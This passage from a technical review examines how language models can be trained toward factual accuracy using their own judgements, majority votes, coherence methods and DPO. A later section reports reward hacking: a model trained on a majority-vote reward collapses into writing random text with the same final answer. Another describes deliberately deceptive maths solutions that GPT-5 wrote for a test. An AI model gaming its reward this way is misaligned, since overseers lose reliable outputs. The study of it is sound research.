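A more direct approach is to show the model its own claim and ask whether it is true. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) does this with a prompt that gives a question, a proposed answer, and two options, A for true and B for false. The score, p(True), is the probability that the model gives to A. The prompt starts with a few worked examples so that the model replies in the right format.

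For biographies, the preparation is the same as in FactTune-MC, including the prompt that turns claims into questions. GPT-3.5 appears to do this preparation well. Zhang and colleagues checked 208 claims from ten biographies by hand and found that all were faithful to the text and only eight were ambiguous.

The methods differ in how they score claims. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, a biography of the baseball pitcher Jesse Foppert contains four claims: that he pitched in Major League Baseball (0.87), that he was born on 20 July 1980 (0.10), that he was born in Los Angeles (0.08), and that he was born in Pennsylvania (0.95). Their scores average 0.50. The date is wrong (he was born on 10 July), and its low score reduces the biography's average. The agreement score would have been the same for 10 July and 20 July, because both answer the same question.

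The model writes 30 candidate answers for each prompt, and Zhang and colleagues rank them. They mark the top 30% as chosen for Llama-1, which they call the weaker model, and the top 50% for Llama-2. They mark the rest as rejected and pair each chosen answer with every rejected one.

They found the untuned model overconfident about its own claims, so they also made a tuned version. They had the model answer 49,862 questions from Wikipedia and 32,500 from BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, 30 times each. A separate language model compared every answer with the known correct one. For the question about the first album by the band Westlife, 20 answers were right and ten named later albums. They then trained the model to say "true" to the right answers and "false" to the wrong ones, keeping all duplicates to preserve the proportions of right and wrong answers.

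That makes about 2.5 million examples marked against an answer key. Zhang and colleagues present the method as free of human annotation and of labelled data from the test domain. The second claim is slightly overstated, because the biography test is scored against Wikipedia, which also supplied more than half of the tuning questions. The tuned version depends on external labels in any case, so only the untuned version belongs with methods that use self-generated pairs.

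The next table gives multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA and the FActScore for biographies, both as percentages. The FactTune-MC row comes from Zhang and colleagues' own attempt to reproduce that method.

| Ranking used in training | Llama-1: TruthfulQA | Llama-1: FActScore | Llama-2: TruthfulQA | Llama-2: FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.60 | 30.72 | 28.90 | 40.54 |
| FactTune-MC | – | 30.92 | – | 42.71 |
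| p(True), untuned | 36.59 | 31.33 | 43.15 | 42.73 |
| p(True), tuned on answer keys | 45.48 | 38.28 | 44.10 | 46.50 |

On biographies, the untuned judgement added 0.6 points for Llama-1 and 2.2 for Llama-2, and FactTune-MC added about as much. With a hundred test biographies, gains this small could easily be due to chance. The tuned version added 7.6 and 6.0 points, so most of the method's gain on biographies comes from the answer keys.

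FactTune-MC did far worse here than in the original experiments. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because they trained on prompts about only 50 people, instead of nearly 300. The people also seem to have been harder for the models. The base models got only 31% to 41% of their facts right, whereas Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for well-known individuals and started from about 69%. If the model knows little about a person, agreement among its answers is a weak guide to which facts are correct.

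The change in biography length is another sign that the two experiments weren't equivalent. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the biographies shrank from about 20 facts to 12 on Llama-1. In the reproduction, they grew from about 25 facts to 32, and the number of wrong facts rose from 16.9 to 21.3. Training on a ranking that rewards omission shouldn't have those effects. So the reproduction is weak evidence against FactTune-MC, though it suggests that the method is sensitive to its set-up.

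### Learning from a judge that is close to guessing

The TruthfulQA results for the untuned version are harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues measured how well Llama-2's p(True) separates right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The untuned model scored 51.33% on TruthfulQA, just above the 50% expected from guessing, yet training on its judgement raised multiple-choice accuracy from 28.90% to 43.15%.

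The way they made the pairs is part of the answer. For the multiple-choice task, the model scored the options that come with TruthfulQA, on 41 training questions, instead of writing its own answers. The option with the highest p(True) became the chosen one. The quality of the pairs therefore depends on how often the right option comes first, which was 32.64% of the time, against 20% to 25% for guessing among four or five options. The right option can come first this often despite a poor AUROC if it also often comes last. This can also happen if the AUROC compares answers across different questions, because the model may rate every option for one question above every option for another.

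Training can favor true answers on balance even when the model ranks the true answer first only about a third of the time. Suppose there are 41 questions with four options each, the model ranks the true option first on 13 of them, and its top option is always chosen over each of the other three. Those 13 questions give 39 correct pairs, in which a true answer is chosen over a false one. The other 28 give 28 backward pairs, in which the true answer is rejected, and 56 pairs of two false answers. Correct pairs therefore outnumber backward ones by 39 to 28.

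A difference in scoring accounts for some more of the gain. Zhang and colleagues score the trained model on the option with the highest p(True), while the base model's figure seems to come from the usual method of comparing the probabilities of the answer texts themselves. If so, the fair baseline for Llama-2 is closer to 32.64% than to 28.90%.

That still leaves the trained model picking the right option about ten percentage points more often than the judgement it learned from. There is almost no gap with the tuned version, where the judge picks the right option 43.97% of the time and the model trained on its ranking scores 44.10%.

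A model can become more accurate than its training labels if the wrong labels are scattered and the correct ones share a pattern. In TruthfulQA, many wrong options are vivid superstitions and many right ones are flat denials ("nothing in particular happens"). The 41 training questions come from the same benchmark as the test, so a preference for flat denials would carry over. GRATH's results also suggested that the style of the answers mattered. The same method gained only about two points on Llama-2's written answers to TruthfulQA, which fits this explanation, although Llama-1 gained much more there.

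An easy control would be to pick the chosen option at random on the same 41 questions and train as before. If accuracy still rose, the training format, rather than the model's judgement, would be responsible.

The untuned judgement is close to guessing on medical questions as well as on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC was 52.75% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, compared with 79.76% on common-sense questions. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that judging an answer is easier than producing one rests on the tuned version. On the medical exam and MMLU, choosing options by the untuned p(True) was slightly less accurate than having the base model choose a letter.

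### Grouping by meaning and voting

Any method that counts agreement has to decide when two answers are the same. FactTune-MC matches words, so it treats "Paris" and "Paris, France" as different, which makes the model look less sure than it is. Tian and colleagues also tried grouping answers by meaning, using GPT-3.5 to judge whether two answers were equivalent, but this worked worse. With 12 samples per question, 79.4% of the facts in Llama-1's biographies were correct, compared with 84.0% for word matching. They suspect that word matching errs consistently in one direction, which leaves the ranking mostly intact, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions and scrambles it. This is plausible, because the ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

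Short answers can be ranked by how often the model gives them, without being split into claims. Zhang and colleagues tested this as a variant of their method. They grouped the sampled answers by meaning, then labeled the largest group as chosen and the others as rejected. Unlike the agreement score in FactTune-MC, this distinguishes a right date from a wrong one, as long as most of the samples are right. If most of Llama-2's answers to the mirror question mention seven years of bad luck, the training reinforces the superstition.

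Accuracy on TruthfulQA was 37.26% for Llama-1 and 42.47% for Llama-2. In another variant, GPT-3.5 picked the most consistent answer, so the labels came from outside the model, and the scores were 38.63% and 40.55%. Both variants scored within about three points of the untuned p(True). The three rankings are very different but gave similar results, which is another reason to suspect that ranking quality doesn't drive the multiple-choice gain.

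Majority voting is more reliable in mathematics and logic, where a program can compare final answers exactly. Prasad and colleagues use it in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) to pair a chosen solution that reaches the most common final answer with a rejected one that reaches the least common. They weight each pair by the gap in votes divided by the number of solutions sampled. If 12 of 16 solutions agree on one answer and a single solution gives another, the pair gets a weight of 11/16. If the vote is 5 to 4, the weight is only 1/16. FactTune-MC doesn't weight its pairs, and weighting them by the difference between the two biographies' scores would be an easy way to stop it from learning from chance differences.

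### Which samples to pair

With ten or more scored samples per question, researchers can choose which ones to pair. Tian and colleagues use every combination. If the scores follow a normal distribution, more than a quarter of those pairs have scores less than half a standard deviation apart. The common alternative is to pair only the highest-scoring sample with the lowest-scoring one.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested that alternative and found that performance stayed level or fell as they increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200. To find out why, they took seven samples from each set of 200: the best, the worst, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four starting models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 trained models.

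The best results mostly came from choosing the sample two standard deviations above the mean and rejecting the one two standard deviations below it. Trained on these pairs, Meta's 2024 model Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 48.18% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, after a correction for length. That was about three points better than with the usual practice. Rejecting the sample one standard deviation above the mean instead gave only 34.63%, because the two answers were too alike.

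Using the worst sample as the rejected answer gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, and Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting. Perhaps the worst of 200 answers is usually so obviously flawed that the model can tell the pair apart without learning anything useful.

In practice, they recommend pairing the best of all the samples, as the chosen answer, with the worst of five random samples, as the rejected one. They treat the worst of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean. In a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the rejected answer's exact position may matter less than avoiding the extreme.

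These experiments used an external reward model and measured general helpfulness, so they don't establish how to pair answers for truthfulness. The lesson about near-identical answers probably still applies. Choosing the best of as many samples as possible is riskier with a confidence score, because a poor answer can score highly. Among 200 biographies, the one with the highest average confidence may well be a short one that states only well-known facts.

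## When a model's own judgement tracks truth and when it does not

Training a model on its own rankings of its answers can make it more truthful only if it judges answers better than it writes them. It often does, but the advantage depends heavily on the subject, and on some questions the model ranks false answers well above true ones.

### Knowing and telling

A model generates text by random sampling, so it may answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, and a single wrong answer doesn't show that it lacks the fact. Calderon and colleagues (2026), cited in *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026), count a fact as known only if a model answers differently worded questions about it consistently. They found that failures to recall stored facts limit factual accuracy more than missing facts do. If so, training that makes recall more reliable could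 improve accuracy without teaching the model new facts.

The training needs a signal for which answers to reinforce. The model's confidence can provide one if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Later results vary with the subject. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, untuned Llama-2's ratings were useful on common-sense questions but close to guessing on TruthfulQA. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Some methods without labels reached an AUROC above 80% on maths solutions, but their confidence was almost as high on political opinions, which have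 no right answer.

Judging an answer may also be easier than writing one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, build on this "generation-verification gap" in mathematics, where checking a solution can take much less work than finding one. Checking a person's birthday, however, requires the same stored fact as stating it. For plain facts like this, most of the advantage of judging probably has to come from comparing many answers.

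### A hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. It has a 70% chance of answering correctly on each of 80 questions and a 20% chance on each of the other 20. Its accuracy on a single try is (80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.2) / 100 = 60%.

If we mark the majority answer to each question as chosen and train the model until it always gives that answer, it gets all 80 easier questions right and all 20 harder ones wrong. Its accuracy rises to 80% without any outside information. Sampling many answers and taking a majority vote would give the same 80% without training, but we would have to repeat the vote each time we asked a question.

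The same training makes the model worse on the 20 harder questions. Before training, it answered each of them correctly one time in five, and a user who asked repeatedly would have noticed that its answers disagreed. After training, it gives the same wrong answer every time.

Good calibration on average doesn't prevent this. Expected confidence, the sum of squared shares that Tian and colleagues tried as a score, is 0.58 on the easier questions and 0.68 on the 20 harder ones. It averages exactly 0.60 over all 100 questions, matching the model's 60% accuracy, so the model looks perfectly calibrated overall. But it is most confident on the questions it usually gets wrong, so a filter that kept only the strongest majorities would keep those first. After training, the model's confidence is 100% and its accuracy is 80%.

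The example depends on the model repeating the same wrong answer. If a model gives the right date 20% of the time and eight wrong dates 10% of the time each, the right date wins the vote. Voting can recover a fact that the model gets wrong four times out of five, if its errors are spread over many different answers. Sampling noise also matters, though less. The majority is right 84% of the time with five tries at one of the easier questions, and 97% of the time with 21 tries.

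*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the general version. If training rewards agreement with the majority, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is true. This training can therefore help a model state what it knows more reliably, but it cannot correct a misconception that most of the model's samples share.

### Labels that support one another

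A vote considers each question alone. Comparing answers across questions draws on more of what the model has stored, and might expose an error that looks plausible by itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM takes a set of claims that already exist, such as the answer options in TruthfulQA, and looks for the set of true and false labels that fits together best according to the model. The score of a labelled set D is

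U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D), the mutual predictability, is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each claim's label when given all the other claims and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both labelled "true". The weight α starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Because contradictions are banned, each claim must get the opposite label from its reverse, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them rate honesty as more harmless in one pair and cheating as more harmless in the other, and they score badly because the labels don't predict each other. The other two are the sensible labelling and its exact opposite, which are equally consistent,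 so only the model's existing sense of what "harmless" means decides between them.

Checking every labelling is impossible with thousands of claims, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds likeliest in view of the rest.
3. Repair any contradiction by trying the consistent options and keeping the best.
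4. Keep the new labels if U rises. If U falls by an amount Δ, keep them anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T).
5. Lower T, which starts at 10, and return to step 2.

A high initial temperature T helps the search recover from bad starting labels. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. The search took two to four steps per claim on average.

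They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models, previously trained only to predict text, on labels from different sources. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent at judging new examples. The maths task uses an 8-billion-parameter model and solutions to school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The other tasks use a 70-billion-parameter model. In the Alpaca task, the model judges which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. The last column shows results for Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a 2022 method that trains a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) to give contradictory statements opposite verdicts.

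| Task | Model asked directly | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | about 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | about 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | about 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |

The model's score on TruthfulQA rose from about 60% to 91% with labels it had supplied itself. This is strong evidence that a model's direct answers can fall far short of the information it has stored. The win over human labels on Alpaca is less impressive than it sounds, because each human training label came from one annotator, while each test label came from the majority vote of four.

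Memorisation could explain part of the TruthfulQA result, because the benchmark has been public since 2021. Wen and colleagues can't inspect Llama's training text, and one of their arguments against memorisation is that the model scores near chance when asked directly. But their main claim is that a model can know answers it doesn't give when asked directly, and it could have memorised those answers. Their assistant experiment, described below, is better evidence because its data was not in the model's pretraining text.

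Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy, and ICM's labels worked better. This is some evidence against the previous section's suggestion that training can tolerate wrong labels if they are scattered, although the comparison put the labels in a prompt and involved no fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels worked better because they fit the model's own understanding of what is correct. If so, the remaining mistakes also fit that understanding, and further rounds of self-judgement are unlikely to remove them.

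ICM labels examples and can rank two existing answers, but it doesn't write answers or make pairs for DPO. Wen and colleagues used a faster variant to label which output in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes answers and training favours those with a high score. According to another Anthropic reward model, the assistant on average matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. One could also have a model write several answers, label them with ICM, and pair a "true" one with a "false" one for DPO, but this work doesn't test that.

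The method also works only with a concept that is already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the model connects quality with the sun. Truth is a much more prominent concept, but it must still organise the particular claims better than any other concept does.

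### What coherence guarantees

Consistency is certain to bring some benefit. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, call a set of probabilities coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all. They restate a theorem that replacing an incoherent set with the nearest coherent one improves the score whatever turns out to be true, provided the scoring rule rewards honest forecasts and also defines "nearest".

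Suppose a model gives 70% probability to the claim that breaking a mirror brings bad luck and 50% to its denial. These add up to 120%, and the nearest coherent pair by squared distance is 60% and 40%. Breaking a mirror doesn't bring bad luck, so the squared error falls from 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 to 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. If the superstition were true, the error would fall by the same 0.02. The correction is guaranteed to reduce the error, but it is small, and the model still gives the superstition a higher probability than its denial.

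A stronger claim comes from Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, who try to explain why methods such as ICM work at all. They consider a complete set of answers, one per question, and define its coherence as

χ = Σₙ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n−1)

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. Its negative is the number of bits needed to describe the answers, so coherent answers are compressible ones. ICM's mutual predictability is a close relative in which each answer depends on all the others, not just the earlier ones.

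In one example, a model assigns a 30% probability to a person using mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Otherwise, the person uses mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, with a probability of 17.5% for each of the four combinations. When each food is considered separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% to 30%), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, with a negative log probability of 1.74 bits, compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Optimising coherence can therefore overturn the majority answer to a single question, which voting never does.

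Finding the most coherent set of answers directly takes too much computation, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks one question and draws a new answer to it based on the current answers to all the others.

The theory links coherence to accuracy through labelled examples. Take N questions with known answers, drawn at random, and a set of answers that costs B bits. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy on all questions differs from the accuracy on the N known ones by at most

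√[(2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With 1,000 labelled questions and δ = 5%, a set of answers that takes 20 bits to encode could be off by 15 percentage points, and one that takes 100 bits could be off by 32. At 1,000 bits the limit is 100 points, so the bound is uninformative. The guarantee is useful only if the answers predict one another very strongly.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods that penalise long descriptions, a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model doing the describing is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They take a pretrained model to be the best available approximation of that process. The proof concerns extremely unlucky outcomes, and they stress that the method with the highest lower bound may not be the best in practice. The framework also assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter, which is only roughly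 true for fine-tuning or for examples in a prompt.

For self-generated pairs, the bigger gap is that the theorem assumes a mixture of labelled and unlabelled questions. The claim that coherence alone should work, without any labels, rests on a conjecture, which Qiu and colleagues support with a heuristic argument that pretraining has already served the purpose of the labelled examples. This argument treats the pretraining text as a source of correct answers, but that text contains a lot of folklore.

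They address the worry that a conspiracy theory could be coherent and false by replying that such a theory contradicts much of the training text, so it takes more bits to encode than the truth. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the true answers. The reply works better for conspiracy theories than for common superstitions. The belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck is consistent with superstitions about black cats and the number thirteen, and plenty of training text mentions all of them together.

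Qiu and colleagues' experiments are preliminary but encouraging. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 100 GSM8K questions per run, 40 rounds of Gibbs sampling raised accuracy from 24.9% to 35.6%, averaged over 100 runs. On separate questions, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers. When the model generated new answers conditioned only on the current ones, runs sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of answers, so the researchers drew half of the new answers from the starting prompt.

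In another test, a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored GPT-5's solutions to hard maths problems. Some solutions were honest, and others GPT-5 had deliberately written to be wrong but convincing. When the small model scored each solution separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. The honest ones scored higher when solutions to related problems were compared by how much they helped to predict one another. Because the deceptive solutions were wrong on purpose, this comparison may not catch a model's ordinary mistakes.

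### Stress tests

The datasets behind these good results are unusually favourable. They contain similar numbers of true and false claims, every claim has a definite answer, and truth is usually the most noticeable difference between the claims. Canavan and colleagues removed these conditions one at a time.

They tested ways of getting true-or-false verdicts from Llama 3.1 models trained only to predict text. Some used prompts, including a method similar to ICM that needs less compute and gives a model its own earlier verdicts as examples. Others used probes, either CCS or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations for "true" and "false" versions of a claim differ most. Easy-to-hard methods trained a probe on simple labelled statements about which number is larger, in the hope that it would also work on harder claims.

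In the salience test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. In one version, the prompt added that a professor agreed with one solution, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent in the model than punctuation or grammar.

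Another test used politicians' statements, which are closer to ordinary factual claims. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method's verdicts matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompt asked about political leaning instead, all the methods classified the statements by leaning. So the methods mostly picked up whichever feature stood out, and the wording of the question had little effect.

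Unbalanced data gave more varied results. On maths solutions, the CCS and PCA probes did considerably worse when every training example was right. Canavan and colleagues were surprised that the probes did as well or better when every example was wrong. They also tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which installed malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at telling malicious sequences from safe ones. The easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model because it never used that training set, but it reached only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model.

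To test unanswerable questions, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle. They measured how much of the total spread in scores came from the maths solutions. This share would be 50% if a method treated both kinds of claim alike, and close to 100% if it put all the opinions in the middle. Every method without labels for the task itself scored below 60%. They acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and some methods seem to have reacted to which dataset a claim came from.

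Attempts to repair the methods combined up to 256 probes, added the easy labelled statements, or did both. On the politicians' statements, only combinations of PCA probes followed accuracy more than political leaning. No combination was reliable across the tests, and those that use the easy statements rely on external labels.

None of these tests involved fine-tuning, so any lesson for DPO is an inference. The salience problem very likely carries over, because DPO trains the model towards whatever feature the ranking follows. Few ordinary questions mention a professor, but answers always differ in length, fluency and tone, and a ranking could follow any of these instead of truth.

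Imbalance should matter less, since every pair has one chosen and one rejected answer. The closest equivalent is a question whose candidate answers are all right or all wrong, where the model can learn only style from the pair. Overconfidence on unanswerable questions may be the most serious of these problems for factual training, because a confident ranking of two invented birthdays looks the same as any other confident ranking.

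### Training on what the model reliably recalls

Becker and colleagues (August 2026) examined the role of the training text in the same difficulty. When people write the answers for supervised fine-tuning, they include facts the model doesn't know, and the model may learn to make confident claims beyond its knowledge. Letting the model write the training answers ought to avoid this.

They took Qwen3-4B-Base, a 2025 model from Alibaba, and 3,468 questions with human-written answers. FLAME, an existing method, replaces the human answers to factual questions with the model's own. Their new method, Recall Rewrite, keeps the human answers but removes what the model can't recall:

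1. Another model, gpt-5-mini, splits each answer into atomic claims and writes five questions about each factual one.
2. The model to be trained answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of its five questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. gpt-5-mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

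About 79% of the factual claims passed. The table shows how the trained models described 500 varied subjects, such as companies and places, and 500 people. The percentages exclude refusals, which are counted out of 500.

| Training answers | Subjects: correct claims | % correct | Refusals | People: correct claims | % correct | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 8,059 | 76.6 | 2 | 5,061 | 36.0 | 4 |
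| Model's own (FLAME) | 7,882 | 73.0 | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0 | 6 |
| Model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 7,842 | 80.1 | 1 | 3,663 | 42.3 | 6 |
| Human-written, only recalled claims | 6,157 | 84.2 | 55 | 2,561 | 56.2 | 252 |

In FLAME, training the model on its own answers, which contained its own errors, made it slightly less accurate than training it on human answers. This shows that a model's own answers aren't necessarily safe to train on, but it isn't evidence against preference pairs, because FLAME has no ranking and no rejected answers.

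Recall Rewrite did much better, largely by refusing to answer. On people, it lost about half of the correct claims and, going by the percentages in the table, almost four-fifths of the wrong ones. The biographies it still wrote had about ten correct claims each, as many as before, while wrong claims fell from about 18 to eight. Part of that improvement must come from refusing to write about the more obscure people. Becker and colleagues also report that the FActScore for these biographies rose from 34.1% to 76.4%, but their version of the score counts every refusal as fully supported.

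A controlled version of the experiment makes the cause clearer by changing only the share of factual claims in the training data that the model could recall, while keeping the questions and the number of refusals fixed. After training on only known claims, 51.8% of the model's claims about people were correct, compared with 39.5% when half the training claims were known and 39.1% when none were. Making half the claims unknown therefore reduced accuracy about as much as making all of them unknown. The model also refused to answer questions about 214 of the 500 people after training on only known claims, but just 13 after training on the half-known mixture, although both training sets contained the same number of refusals. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, so the share of unknown claims that causes this much harm may differ for others.

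In Recall Rewrite, people wrote the claims and gpt-5-mini judged whether the model's answers supported them, so the method is not strictly self-generated. It keeps a claim only if a person wrote it and the model can reproduce it, which is a stricter test than agreement among the model's own samples. A misconception the model holds therefore stays out of the training data if it is absent from the human answer.

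Spreading FactTune-MC's 20 samples per claim over several differently worded questions could still improve the ranking of self-generated pairs. Without drawing more samples, this would detect answers that the model gives only in response to one phrasing, though not false beliefs that it repeats under every phrasing.

### When the vote becomes the target

In the methods discussed so far, the model's judgement stayed fixed during training. If the model being trained is also the judge, its judgement changes along with its answers. Shafayat and colleagues studied this with reinforcement learning on maths problems. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. Each solution got a reward of 1 if it reached the most common final answer for that problem, and 0 otherwise.

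At first this worked about as well as rewards based on the answer key. Accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems roughly doubled at its peak, and with two of the three training sets that peak matched training with the answer key. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final level reached with the answer key, and then collapsed.

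The reward rose sharply as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The reward measures only agreement, so giving the same answer to everything earns the maximum reward, and at some point the model found this easier to learn than solving the maths problems.

In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority-vote training widened the gap between what Qwen2.5-3B could work out and what it stated. After 846 steps, the model correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers got the full reward because all the model's samples agreed.

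Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. The first is to stop training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. Setting aside 1% of the data was enough for this. The second is to collect all the votes from the original model before training and keep them fixed, which was stable and did about as well. The last is to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which one can identify by how strongly the model's answers agree. Trained this way, the model kept improving through three passes over the data. When the answers strongly agree, the majority is presumably usually right, though in the hundred-question example it was usually wrong.

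Wen and colleagues point to evidence that Qwen models had already seen benchmark problems, to the point that even random rewards improve their scores. Some of the early gains that seem to come from learning from the vote could therefore come from recalling memorised answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), which analyses when vote-based rewards can stand in for checked answers, still describes the matter as unsettled.

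A single round of DPO on pairs that the original model has already ranked resembles the stable version, in which the votes never change. The model is unlikely to collapse onto one answer, but it is still trained toward the wrong answer when the majority is wrong. Collapse becomes more likely if the trained model ranks new pairs for the next round, because any habit that raised agreement in the first round then helps decide the labels in the second.

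## Direct preference optimisation and the beta parameter

DPO changes the model's probabilities in response to every ranking, including incorrect ones. The beta parameter, which is meant to limit that change, limits it less than its definition suggests, especially when each pair has a single label and no measure of how uncertain that label is.

### From a reward to a loss

Take one question, and suppose that some reward function gives each possible answer y a score r(y). Write p(y) for the answer's probability under the policy and q(y) for its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a goal that earlier methods shared, which is a high average reward without straying far from the reference model. Training should maximise the average of

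r(y) − β · log(p(y)/q(y))

over answers drawn from the policy. The logarithm is the answer's log-ratio. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The penalty is there because, as Tian and colleagues explain, a model that maximises reward alone tends to exploit quirks of the reward function.

The policy that does best on this goal has a simple form:

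p*(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the goal. What remains is β · log Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and p*. A divergence is never negative, so the goal is highest when p equals p*.

Suppose the reference model answers the mirror question with "The glass breaks" 40% of the time and with seven years of bad luck 60% of the time, and that the true answer has a reward of 1 and the false one 0. With a beta of 1, the best policy gives the true answer 64% of the time. That rises to 83% with a beta of 0.5 and 99.99% with a beta of 0.1.

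Nobody can compute this policy directly for real text, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. But solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(p*(y)/q(y)) + β · log Z

so the reward is beta times the log-ratio, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the question.

The last part of the derivation is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that gives the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another as σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on this difference, so the term with Z cancels.

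Now write u for the chosen answer's log-ratio and v for the rejected answer's, both measured on the policy in training. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice in the data:

loss = −log σ(β · (u − v))

The reward function has disappeared from the formula, and the policy's own log-ratios do its work.

Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, so DPO can learn from a pair which answer is better, but not whether either answer is good. The derivation also finds the best policy for whatever reward produced the labels, so if the model's confidence decided the ranking, DPO optimises for confidence rather than truthfulness.

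### One pair in numbers

When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693, on every pair. Suppose that after some training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +1 and the rejected answer −2. The policy now gives the chosen answer about 2.7 times its original probability and the rejected answer about 0.14 times. The gap between the log-ratios is 3. With a beta of 0.1, the margin (beta times the gap) is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554. With a beta of 0.5, the margin is 1.5 and the loss is 0.201.

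A margin of 3 requires the log-ratios to differ by 30 at the smaller beta and by 6 at the larger one. These differences change the odds between the two answers by factors of about ten trillion and about 400, respectively. A smaller beta therefore lets the model move much further from the reference model.

The gradient determines how hard a pair pushes on the model:

gradient = −β · σ(−β(u − v)) · [∇log p(chosen) − ∇log p(rejected)]

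Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The middle factor is the probability that the policy's implied rewards assign to the wrong order. It is near 1 when those rewards strongly favour the rejected answer and near 0 when they strongly favour the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate. Beta scales the whole gradient.

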